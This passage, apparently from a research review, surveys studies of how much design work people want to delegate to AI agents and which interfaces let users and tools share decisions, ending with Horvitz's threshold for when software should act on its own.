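Hong and colleagues saw each participant in the trial of Cieran only once, doing one kind of job, so the trial can't show whether users divide into delegators like E2 and controllers like E1. E2 might have refused the same help with a poster, or with colour maps on a quieter day. Gong and Chen's advice to match control to experience is also based on dividing users into types. To test whether such types exist, researchers have to follow the same person across different tasks, or through different moments of one task.

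### The same people rating nine jobs

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. It covered 45 jobs that an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person read short descriptions of nine jobs, one picked at random from each area, and rated how much of each job they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The scale ran from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (the entire job).

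Travel had the highest average, 2.40, and mental health the lowest, 1.51. Creative work had the second lowest, 1.93. It covered writing, video, game design, research for creative projects and visual design (making illustrations or mock-ups from a text description). In 18.3 per cent of the answers about creative work, people wanted AI to do none of it, compared with 16.0 per cent across all areas. On average, people wanted a moderate amount of help with creative work, only slightly less than in other areas.

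The area of life explains only roughly 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The variance, a measure of how far numbers spread around their average, is about 1.67 for all the individual answers and about 0.07 for the nine area averages. The rest of the variation comes from chance and from differences between people, between jobs within an area, and in how particular people see particular jobs. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how much each of these contributes.

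They do report which other answers were associated with wanting more automation. Each figure below is the estimated difference on the 0-to-4 scale with everything else in their statistical model held constant.

| Difference between two answers | Difference in automation wanted |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent to do this job | +0.47 |
| One point more desire for the AI to lead a human-AI team | +0.20 |
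| Having used AI for this job before | +0.16 |
| One point more expectation of saving money | +0.07 |
| One point more worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 |

Worry about fulfilment is clearly but modestly linked to the wish to delegate. Going from no worry to extreme worry would lower people's answers about delegating by about 0.3, whereas going from no trust to complete trust would raise them by about 1.9. Both figures are averages over all nine areas. Wheeler and colleagues did not test whether fulfilment matters more in creative work than in chores such as cancelling a subscription, though one might expect it to.

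People's general attitude to AI added almost nothing once the model included their trust in the agent for the particular job. This may be weaker evidence against fixed types of user than it seems, because someone who likes AI will probably trust it with most jobs, so the trust figure may already include much of the effect of attitude. The figure also combines differences between people with differences in how much the same person trusts AI with different jobs. Only the differences between people would support the idea of types.

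Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between how much collaboration people thought a job needed and how much of it they wanted to hand over to the AI. They also asked people to describe how the AI should do the job. Of the 2,156 usable descriptions, 66 per cent included requests for help or joint work, 48 per cent included requests for the AI to carry out the job, and 26 per cent included both.

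Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the agent to do much of the work while they keep some involvement or the final say. The evidence is stronger for involvement than for the final say, because only 8.8 per cent of the descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overruling the agent's work. But the researchers hadn't asked about approval, and some people may have taken it for granted.

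All of these answers are about imagined agents, and 62 per cent of the participants described their attitude to AI as positive or very positive.

### When design is the day job

People who do creative work for a living may be more reluctant to hand it over to AI. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task completely. The average rating was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1 per cent of all tasks but only 17.1 per cent of those in arts, design and media. One worker in that sector wanted AI to take over repetitive parts of the workflow but wanted "no content creation."

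The two surveys differ less than they seem to. An average of 1.93 on Wheeler's scale corresponds to 2.93 on Shao's, which is also just below the midpoint. If every task in a field averaged 2.93, the share of tasks above the midpoint would be zero, even though the workers would want a fair amount of automation. The 17.1 per cent figure therefore shows that most creative tasks averaged below the midpoint, but not how far below.

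Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). Desire to automate also correlated weakly with fear of job loss (−0.22). Shao and colleagues averaged the ratings for each task, so these correlations describe differences between tasks and can't show whether two illustrators disagree about the same task, as E1 and E2 did.

The wish to delegate can also change between stages of one project. *Balancing Automation With Designerly Autonomy* (Süner-Pla-Cerdà, 2026) draws on 105 questionnaires from industrial designers and design students, 34 records of how designers had used AI in their work, and 18 interviews in which people sketched and described the tools they would like. Students at a Turkish university collected the questionnaires and records and held the interviews.

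Designers welcomed AI for background research, early ideas and turning a settled idea into realistic pictures. Early in a project, a vague or inconsistent result does little harm. They began to struggle at the detailing stage, when they had to describe in words the exact form or material they had in mind. Rewriting prompts, feeding in sketches and screenshots, and moving files between programs used up much of the time they had saved.

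Designers wanted automation late in the process as well as early. They asked for software that would add dimensions to drawings, find errors in 3D models and check whether a factory could make a part. Süner-Pla-Cerdà concludes that designers lost control more because the tools were hard to steer than because they automated too much. If so, designers kept the detailing to themselves partly because the tools did it badly, and they might be willing to delegate more of it if the tools improved.

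Not everyone welcomes automation early on. The app and website designers whom Khan and colleagues interviewed wanted control over the search for ideas, the stage at which the industrial designers were most relaxed about automation. The difference may come from the two professions or from the questions the studies asked. Süner-Pla-Cerdà doesn't say how many people raised each theme, so it is hard to tell how far the industrial designers agreed.

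### Working beside an agent in Figma

A designer's wish to take part can even change during a single request. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in Figma, where designers lay out apps and web pages on a shared canvas. They first gave ten professional designers an agent that built its designs step by step in full view. Watching it made the designers want to join in, for example by fixing an element or borrowing a half-finished one. But the agent could not tell its own changes from theirs, and it sometimes misread their edits or undid them. Designers who ran into this stopped editing while it worked, which could have looked in the logs like a preference for delegating.

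Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which keeps track of who changed what:

1. The designer calls CLEO by name and says what they want. They can select objects on the canvas to show what they mean.
2. CLEO compares the canvas with how it looked when the agent last stopped, and so finds what the designer has changed in the meantime.
3. A language model writes a plan of one or two lines. It then chooses from 38 operations, such as creating a frame or changing a font, and the results appear on the canvas as it works.
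4. CLEO compares the canvas before and after these operations and separates the agent's changes from any that the designer made at the same time.
5. If the designer's changes conflict with the general direction of the plan, CLEO updates the plan. Otherwise it keeps the plan and works around the changes. Its instructions forbid it to undo them unless the designer asks.
6. CLEO checks what is still missing and repeats steps 3 to 5, up to ten times in all.

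The designer can edit the canvas, give a new instruction or stop the agent at any point.

Twelve professional designers used CLEO for two jobs. They filled an empty section of a portfolio website to match the rest of it, then designed a start-up's web page from scratch. On the second day of the study, they watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each consisting of one request and everything that happened until the agent finished or the designer stopped it. They sorted the designers' behaviour into five kinds:

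| What the designer did during the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

While the agent worked, designers edited the element it was building, finished a step it had not reached yet, or copied a half-finished piece to develop separately. They also made changes by hand to show the agent what they wanted.

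The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because designers did at least two of these things in 143 of the 255 turns. In 54 turns, about a fifth, the designer both left the agent alone and worked alongside it during a single request, so these designers did not always delegate or always take part.

Designers may still have differed in how often they did each thing. Son and colleagues pooled the turns of all twelve and do not give shares for each person. Each designer took between 12 and 33 turns, so the most active designer counts almost three times as much in the pooled figures as the least active one.

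### From watching to editing

From the recordings and interviews, Son and colleagues identified six triggers, meaning reasons why a designer who was watching decided to step in.

| Trigger | Share of turns | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work fell below an acceptable standard | 15.3% | Editing, instructing or stopping |
| The agent misread the task | 10.6% | Editing, instructing or stopping |
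| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% | Instructing or stopping |
| The designer wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.5% | Editing |
| The design was ready for fine detail | 9.8% | Editing |
| The unfinished work gave the designer a new idea | 4.3% | Editing |

They combined these triggers with the designers' circumstances in a decision model of what someone does during a turn. In an invented example, a designer asks CLEO to build the top section of a start-up's web page. She has never seen it do this and doesn't know how well it will perform, so she watches from beginning to end. When CLEO puts a heading in the wrong place, she leaves it there to see whether the agent will correct it.

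Next she asks for a row of three product cards. She now has a fair idea of what CLEO can do, and she still has to choose photographs for another section, which matters much more to her at that moment, so she leaves the agent alone. Once she has picked most of the photographs, her own work is less pressing and she looks back at the canvas. CLEO has finished one card and started the second. Seeing the first card, she realises that she wants much more white space than she had imagined.

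Her response depends on whether she has other work to do, whether the change is easier to show than to describe, and how she expects the agent to react. She has finished with the photographs, dragging the text is easier than describing the gap, and she expects CLEO to handle the change. So she adjusts the first card while CLEO builds the next one. CLEO recognises that the new spacing is hers and keeps it.

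She would have given an instruction instead if she still had photographs to choose and could describe the change in a sentence. If she had not known how to fix the problem, or had decided that the agent couldn't do the task, she would have stopped it. She might also have done nothing, as four of the real designers sometimes did when they had their own work to do and found it a burden to correct the agent.

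The same invented designer watches, delegates and edits within a few minutes. P9, a real designer, was one of four who accepted faults when busy, but also one of those who preferred to adjust details such as spacing by hand.

Son and colleagues revised the model until it accounted for the 255 turns and have not yet tested its predictions, so its fit to those turns is little evidence of how well it would work for other designers. The reasons in the model come from people explaining their behaviour afterwards, and they may have given reasons for what was really habit or impulse. The model also does not rule out lasting differences between people. Some may always find it easier to show a change than to describe it, or may object to sloppy work sooner than others.

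### What better agents would change

Poor work and misread tasks, both failures of the agent, make up 66 of the 178 cases, or 37 per cent, if each trigger counts once per turn. Son and colleagues built the first version of their agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including product design, architecture and animation. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's written brief and files and does the whole project alone. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's work did.

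In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By mid-2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Failure is becoming a less frequent reason for users to step in, but it is still a common one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

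The index can't show whether the other reasons are shrinking too. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with people, so a written brief and some files were enough for every project in it. An agent could succeed at all 240 and still be of limited use to a client who finds out what they want only by seeing it.

Even a good brief leaves things out. Mazeika and colleagues tried judging the work against detailed checklists but gave up because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time. But agreement is easy when almost everything fails, and it may drop as agents produce more designs that are nearly good enough.

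More capable agents would affect each of the remaining triggers differently. Designers will probably keep thinking of new tasks, and may think of more if the agent can do more. The wish to see a result sooner should fade as agents get faster, since nobody needs to take a half-finished web page if the whole page appears in two seconds. Readiness for fine detail may depend on how well the agent has learned the designer's taste.

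New ideas from unfinished work are the hardest to blame on the agent's weakness, because following instructions better doesn't help with a preference the user doesn't have yet. These ideas appeared in only 11 turns, but many participants said that watching CLEO brought out preferences they had not considered. P6 in the Cieran study likewise discovered that they liked simple colour maps while choosing between pairs.

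A designer could still discover that preference from a finished page. Seeing the work halfway helps most when later changes take a lot of work. In the invented example, the designer who spots the spacing problem on the first card has one card to fix, but if the agent can redo a hundred cards in a second, she loses little by noticing at the end. However, she may anchor on a finished page and polish it, never finding out that she wanted something else. Son and colleagues did not vary the agent's speed or ability, so their study can't show how these effects balance.

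Better agents may not make everyone want to delegate more. Wheeler and colleagues' survey found a link between trust and automation, which suggests that many people would delegate more to an agent they trusted more. But Shao and colleagues had AI experts rate how well current systems could do each task, and these ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with workers' wish for automation. An illustrator who enjoys drawing, or who values making the decision for its own sake, has no reason to do so less because the software has improved.

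### How much lies in the person

Suppose that two designers say how much of two jobs they would hand over, on the scale from 0 to 4. Their answers could differ in several ways:

| First designer: resize a banner / choose a concept | Second designer: same jobs | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | In the person |
| 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 | In the task |
| 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | In how each person sees each task |

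Only the top row shows a delegator and a controller in the usual sense. The designers in the bottom row want the same amount of automation on average, but a tool that treated them alike would suit neither. Their preferences might last for years, or the first designer might have been tired of banners that day. Researchers would have to ask both designers about the same jobs again to find out.

Some of the necessary data already exist. Everyone in Wheeler's survey rated nine jobs, so the researchers could calculate how closely each person's answers resemble one another and thus how much of the variation comes from differences between people. Shao's workers rated about four tasks each, enough for a rougher calculation. Son and colleagues could check whether the designers who most often left CLEO alone on the portfolio also did so on the start-up's page. None of these researchers asked people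 about the same job on different days, so they can't separate a lasting view of one task from a passing mood.

A new experiment could do that by having the same designers carry out several kinds of job with an agent, each at least twice and some days apart. On a random half of the occasions, they would also have urgent work of their own. If the decision model is right, nearly everyone will leave the agent alone more often when they are busy. Ranking the designers by how much they delegate would show how much depends on the person. If those who delegate most on one job and day also delegate most on the others, people have a general tendency to delegate more or less, even though everyone adapts to the situation. If the ranking changes from job to job but stays the same when a job is repeated, people have stable preferences about particular tasks. If it changes even when the same job is repeated,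 delegation depends mostly on the moment.

The evidence so far rules out a fixed division between people who always delegate and people who always take part, because designers switched between the two during a single request. But it doesn't show that everyone has the same underlying preferences. E1 and E2 had the same task, the same tool and no competing work, yet they asked for opposite things, so the situation alone can't explain their disagreement. Asking E2 about a poster as well would show whether they prefer to delegate in general or only doubt their own judgement of colour maps.

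## Interfaces that divide decisions between user and tool

A designer who watches, delegates and edits within a few minutes needs an interface that supports all three. Many support only one or two. A gallery of finished posters lets people choose one but not change it, while a panel of sliders lets them change a poster but doesn't help them find a good starting point.

Suppose the health agency's analyst has to make a poster for a free asthma clinic. The poster needs a photograph of a child, the agency's logo, a headline, the date and address, and a coloured panel behind the text to keep it readable. Six kinds of interface could help, and the analyst would have to do something different with each.

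| Interface | What the user must know | Decision the user keeps | What the tool does next | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked set | Which poster is best when they see it | Judging and accepting | Finishes the chosen poster or makes more like it | The set contains no good poster |
| Sliders | What each slider changes | Refining | Redraws the poster at once | The slider they need is missing or stops too soon |
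| Prompt | How to put a wish into words | Setting the goal and judging the result | Makes or remakes the poster | It changes something the user wanted to keep |
| Guided steps | What they want, but not where the menus are | When to run each step, and with what values | Explains the next step and does the dull ones on request | It slows down people who know the steps |
| Editable plan | How the job breaks down into steps | What the steps are and who does each one | Does its own steps and waits at the user's | The plan looks sensible but the poster doesn't work |
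| Editable intermediate results | What a good half-finished poster looks like | Accepting, repairing or redoing each stage | Builds the next stage on the accepted one | An early mistake carries through to the end |

Cieran's pairs of colour maps are the smallest possible set to choose from, and Chan's optimiser offered a set only at the end.

### Galleries and sliders

A gallery suits an analyst who can recognise a good poster but couldn't describe one. It doesn't help if every layout has the same flaw, such as a headline across a child's face, and people may not look at the gallery. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports on 808 sessions with an online tool for designing a toy car to drive as far as possible in 30 seconds. The software kept breeding new cars from earlier ones, and users could build their own with sliders or pick from galleries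 of cars it had already tested.

Three of the galleries were meant to show cars that were both good and varied. To fill one, the software grouped the cars by average wheel size and kept the best in each group. A fourth gallery showed a random selection. In half the sessions, people only watched the software work. In 36 per cent they used the editor but none of the sorted galleries, and in 14 per cent they used both.

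Among people who did more than watch, those who opened a sorted gallery improved on their first cars by an average of 373 per cent, while the rest improved by 197 per cent. But they also stayed for about 23 minutes, compared with 9 for the rest, and longer sessions generally produced better cars. People who picked cars from the galleries did not do clearly better than those who used only the editor. Neither this study nor Walton and colleagues' laboratory study with 12 engineering students gave convincing evidence that the sorted galleries helped more than a random selection.

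Sliders let the analyst adjust a poster that is nearly right, but someone has to decide which sliders to show. Some tools make them from the user's own words, so that a request for a calmer poster produces a slider for calmness. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that has a language model answer the same request several times, then makes sliders from the ways the answers differ. If twenty drafts of the clinic poster differed mainly in how crowded they were, a similar design tool could offer a slider for crowding, even if the analyst hadn't thought to ask for one.

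### Doing the whole job or guiding the user through it

Software can make a poster for someone who has never used a design program, or help them make it themselves. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches with 20 people, using two copilots (AI assistants inside another program) built for the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the design program Figma. About half of the participants often used spreadsheets, and none had used Figma.

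One of the Figma tasks was to copy a web page with a login form and a product page. With the automatic copilot, a language model interpreted the user's typed request, and the software looked for a matching ready-made function and ran it. The guided copilot instead listed the steps: draw two frames, add boxes for the username and password, label them, insert the product picture and link the button to the product page. It also showed pictures of the icons to click. For trivial steps, such as creating a frame, it offered a button that did the step, and users could first correct the details taken from their request.

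The other Figma task was to make an interactive project timeline. In Google Sheets, people either charted the sales of the five best-selling products, or coloured all quantities above 40 and looked up product names in another sheet. Each participant did one task in each program with each copilot.

| | Automatic copilot | Guided copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the whole task, Sheets | 0 of 20 people | 11 of 20 people |
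| Finished the whole task, Figma | 0 of 20 people | 6 of 20 people |
| Average share of the task completed, Sheets | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the task completed, Figma | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Sheets | 12% | 82% |
| Accuracy on the completed part, Figma | 5% | 40% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all tasks | 192 | 89 |

Eighteen people felt more in control with the guided copilot than with the automatic one in Sheets, and 16 did in Figma. About 75 per cent of retries with the automatic copilot involved undoing its mistakes, and six people gave up on it. With the guided copilot, only 15 per cent of retries were corrections, and 55 per cent were improvements such as resizing a shape.

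Users said full automation saved time on simpler visual tasks, but it did not come first on completion, accuracy or control in either program. Six of the 20 participants preferred it, mostly men who worked in computer science. One of them didn't care how to make shapes in Figma and was happy to get a template to improve. Another participant, who was over 55, had little patience for experimenting and said, "I just want it to do it for me."

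The experiment put the automatic copilot at a disadvantage. Khurana and colleagues wanted it to fail sometimes, as real products did. It had to attempt the whole job, but it could go wrong when a request needed more than one of its ready-made functions, and the researchers had chosen tasks with several stages. For example, when someone asked it to colour the quantities above 40, it might colour the entire sheet. The guided copilot also made mistakes, but each one usually affected only one step.

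The scoring also favoured guidance, because Khurana and colleagues checked people's work against an ideal sequence of features, such as using the rectangle tool for the input boxes. The guided copilot taught sequences of this kind. It also had pictures and a different method of searching the instructions, so the two tools differed in more than their amount of automation.

The experiment does show how badly automating a whole job can work when the software is unreliable. Suppose a web page takes five steps and the software gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If it runs them all without stopping, the page is right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time. If it stops after each step, a user who notices a mistake can fix it before going on. At 99 per cent per step, an uninterrupted run succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and most of the stops are a nuisance. As AI models improve, guided steps should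 therefore lose much of their advantage for people who only want the page.

They may keep it for people who want to learn the program. Sixteen of the 20 said that the guided copilot helped them learn more than the automatic one, and about half applied what they had learned in Figma to later tasks. But some experienced users wanted fewer steps and more automation, so Khurana and colleagues tried a version for Photoshop that skipped any step the user had already done. Four experienced users and six beginners liked it, though a researcher secretly chose which step to show next.

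### Prompting changes to an app

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, gives a better picture of what prompts can do. It tested Figma Make, which produces working designs from a typed conversation. The participants were 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who plan products and work with designers but don't usually design. All had at least two years' experience in their job and used Figma at least once a month. Half of each group, chosen at random, worked with Make, and the other half edited by hand. All four researchers work at Figma, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

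Every participant made three changes to a social media app: creating a dark version, adding a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and making a comment panel that opened with a click. They had a picture of each finished design to match. Participants using Make attached the starting design to a prompt, sent as many further prompts as they liked, and could finish by hand. A moderator stopped the timer once the result matched the picture.

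| Estimated effect of Make | Product designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the dark version | 1 min 21 s longer (could be chance) | 3 min 13 s shorter (could be chance) |
| Time on the menu option | 1 min 10 s shorter (could be chance) | 4 min 34 s shorter |
| Time on the comment panel | 7 min 41 s shorter | 15 min shorter |
| Share who finished the comment panel | 2 points higher (could be chance) | 38 points higher |

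Across both professions, Make cut the total time by about 15 minutes, or 27 per cent. The saving is about 20 per cent when each task counts equally, so that the long third task doesn't dominate. Product managers saved almost 23 minutes. For designers, the estimated saving was seven and a half minutes in one analysis, which was barely statistically significant, and three minutes in another, which was not significant.

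These times cover only people who finished. Just 56 per cent of the managers completed the comment panel, and many more completed it with Make than without it. If Make helped slower managers finish who would otherwise have failed, it saved managers more time than these figures show.

The evidence on quality is weaker, because participants rated their own designs and no independent judge did. With Make, 20 per cent said their designs were much better than they could have made in Figma outside the study, compared with 2 per cent of those who worked by hand. The shares who said their designs were much worse were 2 per cent with Make and 14 per cent by hand. The difference was clear among product managers but not among designers. A finished design also had to match the picture, so there was little room for one to be better than another.

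The picture also limits what the experiment can show about delegation. Someone had already decided what the app should look like, so participants only handed over the work of carrying out that decision. The analyst with the clinic poster has no such picture. Even with one, people needed an average of 5.2 prompts for the comment panel, and some prompts failed because Make didn't produce an editable design. Without one, the analyst would use some prompts to work out what they wanted and would find it harder to spot an unwelcome change. One of Khurana's participants had this problem when the automatic copilot kept putting back things they didn't want on a simple login page.

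### Plans and half-finished work

With an editable plan, the analyst can decide who does each step before the tool makes anything. For the poster, the plan might be to gather the facts about the clinic, write the headline, find a photograph, lay everything out and check that people can read it from across a corridor. The analyst might write the headline themselves, because they know which words patients use, and give the rest to an agent.

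Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, built a tool of this kind for scientists reading research papers. It works like this:

1. The user highlights a question in a document, and the agent proposes several plans.
2. The user picks one, then edits, adds or deletes steps and assigns each to themselves or the agent.
3. The agent works through its steps and pauses at the user's. The user can also have it stop after every step.
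4. The user can correct the output of a step, such as a list of papers, before the agent uses it in the next one.
5. If the user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, the software replaces them.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface to the same agent on questions from their own projects. On a five-point scale, the typical rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat. For ease of use, it was 4 with Cocoa and 4.5 with the chat. That difference could easily be chance, but a study this small could also miss a modest loss in ease of use. The participants found the two about equally useful.

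How people spent their time changed more. They spent 34 per cent of the session reading the agent's output, compared with 54 per cent in the chat. They spent another 15 per cent correcting it or doing steps themselves, compared with 3 per cent for the nearest equivalent in the chat. Correcting an early step also took less effort than finding the mistake at the end, but changing the plan could remove old steps that people still wanted to consult.

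In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, including steps that Cocoa had assigned to the user. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said they didn't have time to do any steps themselves. Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more steps for themselves, especially forming the main ideas and writing arguments. They had volunteered to continue, so they may not be typical. Still, people in short trials of design tools may also seem more eager to delegate than they would be in their own work.

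The analyst can't tell from a plan that the chosen photograph leaves no room for the headline, so the tool has to stop and show a half-finished poster. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) tested such stops in a tool that animates line drawings. Given a sketch of a bird on a branch and a description of the motion, the software first identifies which pen strokes belong to the bird and which to the branch, colours them differently and stops. The user can accept the grouping, move strokes between objects by hand or ask for another attempt. The software then proposes a path for each object and stops again before making the animation.

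Eight people, mostly students, animated two drawings this way and two by hand in the same program. Grouping the strokes and setting the paths took a typical participant 72 seconds with AI and 233 seconds without it. The median reduction in a participant's time was 71 per cent, counting the time spent checking and correcting but not the time the software took to make the animation. They felt no less in control with AI, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 5.5 by hand.

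| What people did with a proposal | Stroke groupings | Motion paths |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it at once | 15 | 12 |
| Repaired it by hand | 1 | 1 |
| Asked for new versions, then accepted one | 0 | 1 |
| Asked for a new version, then repaired it | 0 | 2 |

The users' reasons suggest when a tool should offer each choice. They repaired small faults by hand, such as a stroke in the wrong group, partly because a new version might spoil what was already right. They asked for a new version when the fault was easy to describe but hard to correct by drawing, such as a bird flying the wrong way. They accepted some flawed paths because fixing them wasn't worth the wait, or because they liked the surprise. For the poster, a user would drag a slightly crooked logo into place but ask in words for a layout that feels less like a warning notice.

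The 27 immediate acceptances don't prove that the proposals were right, because no independent judge assessed the proposals or the animations, and some participants expected the next stage to fix small faults. Trinh and colleagues didn't test a version that ran without stopping, so they can't say whether the stops improved the results. Khurana and colleagues tested an automatic version but not one without AI. An experiment comparing a version with stops, an automatic version and a version without AI on the same poster would show how much of the benefit comes from the AI and how much from the stops.

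### A finished draft with editable parts

The same finished draft can serve both E2, who could accept it, and E1, who could adjust it, only if users can change its parts separately. If an image generator returns the clinic poster as a flat picture, the analyst can't retype the headline. *CreatiPoster* (2025) instead produces an editable poster, and *PosterCopilot* (2025) builds one in layers that users can revise over several rounds.

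The software also has to keep the user's changes when it redoes the rest. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *iPoster*, do this for layouts. They describe each element by five numbers: its type, the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height. The software begins with a random layout and improves it in many small steps. After each step it puts back every number that the user has fixed:

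x ← M · x_user + (1 − M) · x_model

Here x is one of the five numbers, and M is 1 if the user has fixed it and 0 if not. Suppose the analyst fixes the logo's type and its size, at 0.2 of the poster's width and 0.1 of its height, but leaves its position open. If the model's next version puts the logo at (0.5, 0.9) with a width of 0.4 and a height of 0.2, the software keeps the new position and resets the size to 0.2 by 0.1. Because the software does this at every step, the model can arrange the other elements around a logo of the right size.

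The same method lets the analyst divide the work with the software in several ways. They can say only that the poster needs a logo and two pieces of text, fix the sizes too, or place the logo exactly and leave the rest to the software. They can also give it a rough layout to tidy up. Each layout takes about 1.1 seconds, so the analyst can try several. Zhou and colleagues measured faults such as overlapping elements but did not test whether people could use the controls well. The software also keeps the user's mistakes, so if they fix a logo over the child's face, it stays there.

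Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on how people use a draft with adjustable parts. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, they report on Atelier, a photo editor they built and tested. A user types a request such as "make the leaves pop". One call to a language model selects suitable operations from a fixed list, and another sets their starting values. The user then sees the changed photograph with one to six controls.

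Each control can work at two levels. In one example, moving a slider called "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 raises the photograph's contrast from 20 to 49, brightens the whites and deepens the blacks. The user can also open the control and set any of these values separately. The main slider then stops changing that value, so it doesn't overwrite the user's setting. The ordinary editing panel stays available.

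Twelve people, half of them professionals, edited one photograph with AI-made controls and another without them. Both versions had the usual tools and some AI features, such as selecting an object with a click. Eleven people preferred the version with the AI-made controls. They took about 17 minutes either way, but made 26 changes a minute by hand with the AI-made controls and 11 without them. With the AI-made controls, they didn't have to search for the right setting, and they seem to have used that time to try things out.

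They also used the same proposals in very different ways. At least a quarter of them accepted none of the AI's proposals unchanged, while another quarter accepted about 60 per cent or more. This variation is consistent with an interface that serves both kinds of user, although each person accepted only two proposals on average. All twelve already knew how to edit photographs, so the study can't show whether beginners would cope with the controls or ignore them.

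People rated their sense of control lower with the AI-made controls, even though they could change everything. When asked to compare the versions directly, six felt more in control without the AI-made controls and three with them. Some didn't understand why the software had chosen these controls and values. Others ran into the limits of what it offered. One pushed the sliders all the way up and still found the effect too weak, and another couldn't turn a boat green.

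The draft can also narrow what people consider. One participant "got a little hooked" on the suggestions and admitted to thinking less. Another said that even a glimpse of the AI's version influenced them, which is a problem for anyone who starts with their own idea. Showing the analyst three quite different posters instead of one might weaken this anchoring, but it would bring back the work of choosing.

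Every extra way to change a draft adds something to learn. In Claude Design, from the AI company Anthropic, the user describes what they need and gets a first version. According to Anthropic, they can then refine it by chatting, commenting on a part, editing it directly or moving sliders that the AI makes. The Decoder reports that these sliders control things like spacing, colour and layout. An analyst who wants more space around the headline therefore has four ways to get it and has to guess which is quickest. The software must also keep track of changes from all four, much as CLEO had to separate the designer's edits from its own.

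A tool can hide most of this complexity from people who don't need it. The clinic poster could open as a finished page with one button to accept it, and show the controls for an element only when the analyst clicks on it. An analyst who wants the tool to decide can then accept the poster as it is, while one who wants to adjust it deals with the controls for one element at a time. The drawback is that people may never find a control they can't see, as with the galleries that most of Walton's users left alone.

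Some people want no draft at all. The Atelier user who worried about being influenced thought it important to be able to turn the AI off completely. Foley (2026) reports in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch* that Canva, a graphic design program, has since added a switch that does this.

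## Who sets the division: the maker, the user or the tool

Canva had to choose the default setting for its "AI off" switch. Every design tool involves a similar choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how developers could give the same agent any of five levels of autonomy, and argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. The maker can fix how much the tool does, the user can change it in the settings, or the software can set it based on the user's behaviour.

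### When a tool should act on its own

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule under which the maker, the user and the tool can all help set the division. Horvitz developed it with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

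The same rule can be applied to the clinic poster. Suppose the analyst has just moved the headline, and the software could rearrange everything else to fit. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility for the analyst:

| | Analyst wants the rest rearranged | Analyst doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Software rearranges it | 1 | 0 |
| Software does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 even when the analyst wants help, because they can rearrange the poster by hand. If p is the probability that they want help, the average utility of each choice is:

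Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Doing nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.5p

The two are equal when 1.5p = 0.9, so the software should act if p is above 0.6. For any four utilities, the threshold is:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, here 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. B is how much better a wanted action is than leaving the user to do the work, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

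A beginner who would lay out the poster badly might get only 0.1 from working alone, which raises B to 0.9 and lowers the threshold to 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. For a designer who has spent an hour placing every element, an unwanted change might be worth −0.6, which raises C to 1.5 and the threshold to 1.5 / 2.1 ≈ 0.71. (Horvitz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but stretching it doesn't change the threshold.) If the software estimates a 65 per cent chance that each of these people wants help, it should rearrange the poster for the analyst and the beginner but not for the designer. People can therefore need different amounts of automation even when the software predicts their wishes equally well.

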